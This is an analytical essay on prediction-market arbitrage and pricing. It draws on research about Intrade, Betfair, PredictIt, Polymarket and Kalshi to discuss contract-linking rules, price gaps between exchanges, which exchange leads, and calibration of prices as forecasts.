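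In Intrade's records, Rothschild and Sethi classify 40 accounts as arbitrageurs because the accounts typically held a position for less than ten minutes. These accounts made up less than 1 percent of traders in the Obama and Romney contracts but 16 percent of the volume. The largest, Trader A, traded almost four million contracts, often selling contracts on all 22 candidates at nearly the same time. It offset more than half of its new positions within the same millisecond.

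Trader A, the largest arbitrageur, made $61,871 from these trades, or about 0.16 cents per share. The most profitable account on Intrade made $867,059, mostly by betting on Obama. Judging by Trader A, arbitrage accounted for much of the trading but little of the profit, so the argument about rewards looks weak for this market. However, the ten-minute rule is crude because it leaves out Trader C, who typically held positions for 42 minutes and made $11,921 without ever having more than $737 at risk.

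The argument about delay is stronger. Rothschild and Pennock found dozens of companies selling arbitrage programs, but none could keep up with every new contract. Fast trading in the presidential market did not correct prices in the market for second place in New Hampshire.

### What happened when exchanges linked contracts

Intrade already had part of the remedy. When a trader who had deposited 40 cents to sell an Obama share at 60 cents then sold a Romney share at 35 cents, Intrade released 35 cents of the deposit, because at most one of the two candidates could win. This made arbitrage cheap, but traders still had to find the contradictions and make the trades.

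PredictIt, an exchange run by a New Zealand university, introduced a similar rule in October 2015. Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, show that before then, prices in each of its three main markets on the 2016 election added up to far more than $1. The totals fell steeply in all three when the rule took effect, so a coincidence is unlikely.

Prices for a full set of competing contracts on PredictIt still added up to more than $1. The exchange took 10 percent of the profit on each winning contract, even when the trader lost on others in the same set, and capped each position at $850. On 6 April 2016, the bids for eight presidential candidates added up to $1.21. The fee cut the certain profit from selling one share of each from 21 cents to 9.1, and the cap limited a trader's total certain profit to about $113, even with the best mix of shares. When the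 bids added up to less than about $1.11, selling equal numbers of every contract could not guarantee a profit. On the Iowa market, which charged no such fee, similar contradictions lasted a few days at most.

Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange, links some contracts but not others. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, studied 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found only seven contradictions during play between the two sides of a single bet, where shares draw on the same orders. They found 290 contradictions, mostly in the final minutes of games, between bets on a team to win and bets on it to win by more than a certain margin. These bets have separate order books even though the second event requires the first.

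The typical contradiction during play lasted 16 seconds, and three-quarters of all 290 contradictions were limited to about 15 shares on average. The gap between bid and ask also widened during play, much as it did on Betfair in 2012. Programs do a lot of this trading, so human inattention can't be the whole explanation. Fear of trading against someone with fresher news would produce the same pattern.

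### One-way conversion on Polymarket

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) provides the closest test of the design argument. For each candidate, Polymarket has a YES share, which pays $1 if the candidate wins, and a NO share, which pays $1 otherwise. In a race between A, B and C, a NO share in A plus a NO share in B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. That is the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share in C. Polymarket lets traders swap the two NO shares for the cash and the YES share at any time, but it does not offer the reverse swap.

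If the YES bids add up to more than $1, as in New Hampshire before the vote, a trader can buy NO on every outcome and convert the shares to cash immediately. If the YES asks add up to less than $1, as they did there after the polls closed, the trader has to buy YES on every outcome and generally wait for the result.

In sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 contradictions on the side without conversion and 36 on the side with it. Traders on PredictIt tended to pay too much for a full set, which might have suggested the opposite pattern. The two sides had similar numbers in an older sample from before Polymarket offered any conversion.

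Gebele and colleagues do not claim that this proves cause and effect. The older market had a different trading system and different amounts of money in it. The evidence on how long contradictions lasted is even weaker. It covers 624 episodes, but 366 of them ran through essentially the whole hour of observation, so their full length is unknown. Only five episodes on the convertible side have an exact duration. Even so, 2,098 against 36 is a large difference between two sides of the same market at the same time, and conversion is the most obvious explanation. Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype of the missing swap. It used about 10 percent more computation than the existing swap when there were five outcomes, and 0.25 percent more when there were 196.

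### Was the profit $40 million or $300,000?

Gebele and colleagues estimate that traders made $1.12 million from these contradictions, nearly all through conversion. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimated in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that arbitrage profits on Polymarket were $39.6 million for markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. For the same period, Gebele and colleagues estimate $291,424, less than 1% of that.

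| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO shares in the same outcome | Counted, $10.6 million | Excluded |
| Time allowed between purchases | 950 blocks (about an hour, by their estimate) | About 10 seconds before a conversion, or 10 minutes for a full set |
| Missing outcomes | Allowed if unlikely, at an estimated price | Not allowed |

The time limit matters because prices move. Someone who buys YES at 40 cents and NO at 50 half an hour later has locked in 10 cents, but may have held an ordinary bet in between and got lucky. A trader who leaves out an unlikely candidate also takes some risk. Gebele and colleagues compared the order books for YES and NO shares in the same outcome over a week and found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

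Their own rules are strict enough to miss real arbitrage, such as a full set that a trader assembled over 15 minutes. But the lower figure is closer to what traders made from contradictions without betting on the outcome. The median profit per conversion has also fallen, from about $1 through July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026.

### The limit of the remedy

An exchange can only link contracts that it runs. Intrade could offset a Romney sale against an Obama sale because it held the deposits for both, but it could not do the same with a bet on Betfair. That is why the arbitrage of 16 August tied up almost 94 cents a share, while Trader A never had more than $9,877 at risk. If Intrade had pooled all its orders that day, its own prices would have been consistent, but Obama would still have been six cents cheaper there than on Betfair.

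## Which price should be read as the forecast when markets disagree?

On 3 October 2012, prices implied a 20 percent chance of a Romney win on one exchange and a 30 percent chance on another. Anyone who wants a forecast has to pick one price or combine them. They might prefer an exchange if its prices react to news first.

### Did Betfair follow Intrade?

Rothschild and Pennock tested this during the 2012 primaries, using the ten contracts in which they had found misaligned prices. They ran regressions that predict each exchange's price from both exchanges' prices 12, 24 and 36 hours earlier. With 2,175 observations, they got these weights:

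| Earlier price | Predicting Betfair | Predicting Intrade |
|---|---|---|
| Intrade, 12 hours before | 0.638 | 1.076 |
| Intrade, 24 hours before | −0.084 | 0.014 |
| Intrade, 36 hours before | −0.347 | −0.129 |
| Betfair, 12 hours before | 0.422 | 0.078 |
| Betfair, 24 hours before | 0.288 | 0.061 |
| Betfair, 36 hours before | 0.077 | −0.101 |

The best guess of Intrade's price twelve hours later was roughly its current price. That is normal in an efficient market, because traders who expect a higher price will buy now and push it up. For Betfair, the best guess was about 60 percent of Intrade's current price plus 40 percent of Betfair's own. If a share cost 50 cents on Intrade and 45 on Betfair, the best guess for Betfair's price twelve hours later would be about 48 cents. In an efficient market, Betfair's traders would already have acted on Intrade's price, since they could see it.

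The 60/40 rule uses only the most recent prices. Over all three readings, Intrade's weights add up to 0.21 and Betfair's to 0.79. If Intrade had stayed at 50 and Betfair at 45 for a day and a half, the forecast for Betfair would be only about 46. Betfair's price therefore tended to follow Intrade's latest moves without closing an old gap.

Some of this may be noise. In a second set of regressions, on price changes, Betfair's own last change has a weight of −0.494, so its moves tended to reverse. If a stray order pushed Betfair's price off by a few cents, it would later drift back toward Intrade's, even if Intrade's traders had not learned anything sooner than Betfair's.

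A lag can't explain the gap between the exchanges. Rothschild and Pennock point out that traders on the slower exchange could have caught up within seconds. A lag on Betfair would also have made Obama's contract cheaper there after good news for him and more expensive after bad news, but it was almost always cheaper on Intrade.

In the general election, Betfair appeared to lead Intrade, a reversal from the spring. Rothschild and Pennock give no figures for this, but it is plausible because Trader B's standing orders were holding Intrade's price in place. Anyone who had learned in the spring to trust Intrade would have been following the exchange that lagged by the autumn.

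### Averages and midpoints

Rothschild and Pennock note that a simple average of the exchanges' prices often does surprisingly well. For 3 October, the average puts Romney's chance at about 25 percent. Averaging helps when the exchanges' errors are unrelated, because the errors partly cancel out. It helps less when one trader is holding up one of the prices. If Betfair's price was right that day, the average was still five points too high.

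Rothschild and Sethi report that averages across several exchanges were especially accurate in 2012 when corrected for the favorite-longshot bias, the tendency for prices of unlikely outcomes to be too high and prices of likely ones too low. The correction lowers a price of 10 cents and raises a price of 90 cents.

Rothschild and Pennock also think the markets worked well on balance, despite the contradictions they found. But Obama's victory is only weak evidence of which exchange was better. Suppose someone thought on election eve that Intrade's price of about 68 cents and Betfair's of 78 were equally likely to be the right probability. Obama's win should have raised their confidence in Betfair only from 50 to 53 percent.

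Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* makes the same argument about the 2024 election, when real-money markets gave Donald Trump about a 60 percent chance of winning and other forecasters gave him about 50 percent. The blogger had been 90 percent confident that the forecasting site Metaculus was right and Polymarket was wrong, and lowered that to 88 percent after Trump won.

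Averages often use the midpoint between the bid and the ask, which summarizes the price well when the two are a cent apart. When traders withdraw their orders, the midpoint can become meaningless. If the best remaining bid is 2 cents and the best ask is 60, the midpoint is 31 cents, though nobody has offered to trade near that price. In the Indiana Senate market, the midpoints added up to about $1.06, so they could not all have been accurate forecasts.

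The problem is worse for conditional probabilities. To estimate a candidate's chance of winning the presidency if nominated, one divides the price of a presidency share by the price of a nomination share. The true prices could lie anywhere between bid and ask, so the lowest estimate is the presidency bid divided by the nomination ask, and the highest is the presidency ask divided by the nomination bid. Here are two invented candidates:

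| | Nomination (bid / ask) | Presidency (bid / ask) | Chance if nominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 80 / 82 cents | 40 / 41 cents | 49–51% |
| Long shot | 9 / 11 cents | 4 / 5 cents | 36–56% |

The bid-ask spreads are the same for both candidates, but the long shot's range is 20 points wide. Nobody could tell from these prices which candidate would be the stronger nominee. Intrade's real prices had the same problem. Romney's conditional price moved by several points from day to day, and Gingrich's by much more, though the underlying chances had probably changed little.

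### The gap between Polymarket and Kalshi

Price gaps between exchanges persisted after Intrade. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) collected more than 100,000 events from ten platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. They used a language model to compare the wording and settlement rules of similar-looking contracts, and checked samples by hand. About 6 percent of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform.

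Gebele and Matthes had good enough price data for seven of the platforms. Even for the most heavily traded contracts, prices typically differed between platforms by 2 to 4 percent after trading costs. When a gap lasted, one platform usually had the higher price for most of the contract's life, as with Intrade and Betfair.

The largest market they studied was on the 2024 presidential election. Traders exchanged $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi, an exchange regulated in the United States. Before the television networks called the result, the price gap between the two averaged about 3 cents after trading costs, and at times it stayed as high as 7 cents.

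Gebele and Matthes give several reasons why such gaps last. One is that exchanges settle similar contracts by different rules. In 2024, Polymarket's Trump share paid $1 if the major networks called the race for him, while Kalshi's paid only if he was inaugurated. A Polymarket share should have cost slightly more, since it would have paid even if Trump had won and then died before the inauguration. A man of 78 has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying within eleven weeks, so this difference was worth about a cent.

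Small differences in the rules are also easy to miss. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on New York City's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. Neither the language model nor the human checker caught the difference.

Another reason is that arbitrage between exchanges ties up money until the contracts settle, as it did in 2012. Interest rates were close to 5 percent in October 2024, so holding both sides until the inauguration cost up to about a cent per share in lost interest. The lost interest and the difference in rules might together explain 2 cents of the gap if Polymarket had the higher price, but they can't explain 7 cents.

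Also, relatively few people could trade on both exchanges, because Kalshi served mainly Americans, whom Polymarket officially excluded. Gebele and Matthes conclude that an event has a separate price on each platform rather than a single "market probability."

### Do the gaps reflect disagreement?

Gebele and Matthes argue that these obstacles cause the gaps, not disagreement about the event. They reason that information about the 2024 election was plentiful, and that everyone knew the result once the networks called it. But the gaps of 3 and 7 cents date from before the call, when people could still reasonably disagree about who would win.

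People who see the same news can also draw different conclusions from it. Most Intrade traders never switched sides in 2012, and Rothschild and Sethi argue that these traders must have interpreted the same public information differently. If Kalshi's and Polymarket's customers differed in a similar way, one exchange's prices would have been consistently higher, which is what Gebele and Matthes found. They also write that prices reflect "platform-local beliefs", which seems to conflict with their claim that disagreement plays no part.

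As in 2012, obstacles to arbitrage can explain why the gap lasted, but different beliefs may be needed to explain why it opened. There is little direct evidence of such beliefs. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared prices on nine betting platforms during 2024. In the seven-platform sample covering most of the year, prices were less closely tied together than they should be if they all followed one underlying probability. Aktuğ and Torul suggest that some platforms may have followed partly different information, but add that out-of-date bookmaker prices could produce the same result. The anomaly disappeared in the last month, when all nine platforms were included.

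### Which exchange led in 2024?

Aktuğ and Torul also estimated how much of the lasting movement in prices began on each platform. As in 2012, the leader changed during the campaign. From May to July, Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill each accounted for 30 to 45 percent of the lasting movement, and Polymarket for 5 to 10 percent. By the autumn, Polymarket's share had risen to 30 to 45 percent. In the final month, after Kalshi opened its election market, the estimates were 44 percent for Polymarket, 41 percent for Kalshi and 6 percent for Betfair.

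The answer also depends on how often prices are sampled. Polymarket led over the full year with five-minute prices, but Betfair led with hourly prices. Aktuğ and Torul attribute Polymarket's speed to an automated market maker. That explanation is doubtful, because Polymarket has used an order book since 2022, according to Gebele and Matthes.

All these estimates are very uncertain. For the full sample, the 90 percent confidence interval for Polymarket's share runs from 2 to 84 percent. The data also contain a new Polymarket price in only about 1 percent of five-minute periods, which is surprisingly few for a market with billions of dollars in trades. Aktuğ and Torul show that infrequent updates can inflate a platform's apparent leadership, and this might have happened with Polymarket.

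Ng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Price Discovery and Trading in Prediction Markets*, found that price leadership depends on how easily people can trade on each exchange and on which way large traders are betting. Both can change within a campaign, so it is unsurprising that the leader changes too.

If one exchange leads and the others copy it, averaging their prices helps much less. Astral Codex Ten suspected that Kalshi, Betfair and PredictIt were mostly following Polymarket before the 2024 election. In that case, averaging the four prices would mostly have reproduced Polymarket's, including any error in it.

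### Was the most active exchange the most accurate?

Clinton and Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign in *Prediction Markets?*. They report that 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and arbitrage opportunities peaked in the last two weeks. The gap between Intrade and Betfair had similarly widened late in 2012.

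These percentages are a poor guide to which exchange's price to trust. The exchanges listed different questions, some much easier than others. A high success rate also doesn't show that the prices are accurate probabilities. If every favorite on an exchange costs 67 cents and 67 percent of them win, the prices are exactly right, even though a third of the favorites lose.

The better test is calibration, which means that shares priced at 70 cents pay out 70 percent of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured it with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le estimated a number *b* that converts a price *p* into a corrected probability *p\**. Leaving out a separate adjustment for any general tilt toward yes or no, the formula is

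*p\**/(1 − *p\**) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*b*</sup>.

If *b* is 1, prices need no correction. If *b* is above 1, they are too close to 50 cents, so favorites are too cheap and long shots too expensive.

Political prices were too close to 50 cents on both exchanges. On Kalshi, *b* was 1.83 for political shares about a week before settlement, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83 percent. Sports prices were close to accurate in the last week before settlement, when *b* was between 0.90 and 1.10, but *b* was 1.24 between a week and a month ahead and 1.74 more than a month ahead.

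The same price can therefore correspond to different probabilities on different exchanges. For political shares more than a month from settlement, *b* was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to about 81 percent on Kalshi and 71 percent on Polymarket. Different prices can also correspond to nearly the same probability. For these shares, 63 cents on Kalshi and 70 cents on Polymarket both correspond to between 71 and 72 percent. An arbitrageur could still profit from the 7-cent difference, even though the two forecasts agree.

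Giving more weight to larger trades may not help either. On Kalshi, *b* was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 shares and 1.19 for trades of a single share, so prices in large trades needed more correction. The evidence for a similar pattern on Polymarket is weak.

The formula can also miss a bias toward one side. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". The "yes" prices in such markets are probably too high, whether the correction for long shots would raise or lower them.

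Le's corrections are too uncertain to convert one exchange's prices into another's. About half of the variation in *b* across types of contract, time horizons and trade sizes is estimation noise. The ranking of the exchanges by *b* also changes with the time horizon. Between two days and a week before settlement, *b* for political contracts was higher on Polymarket (2.08) than on Kalshi (1.83).
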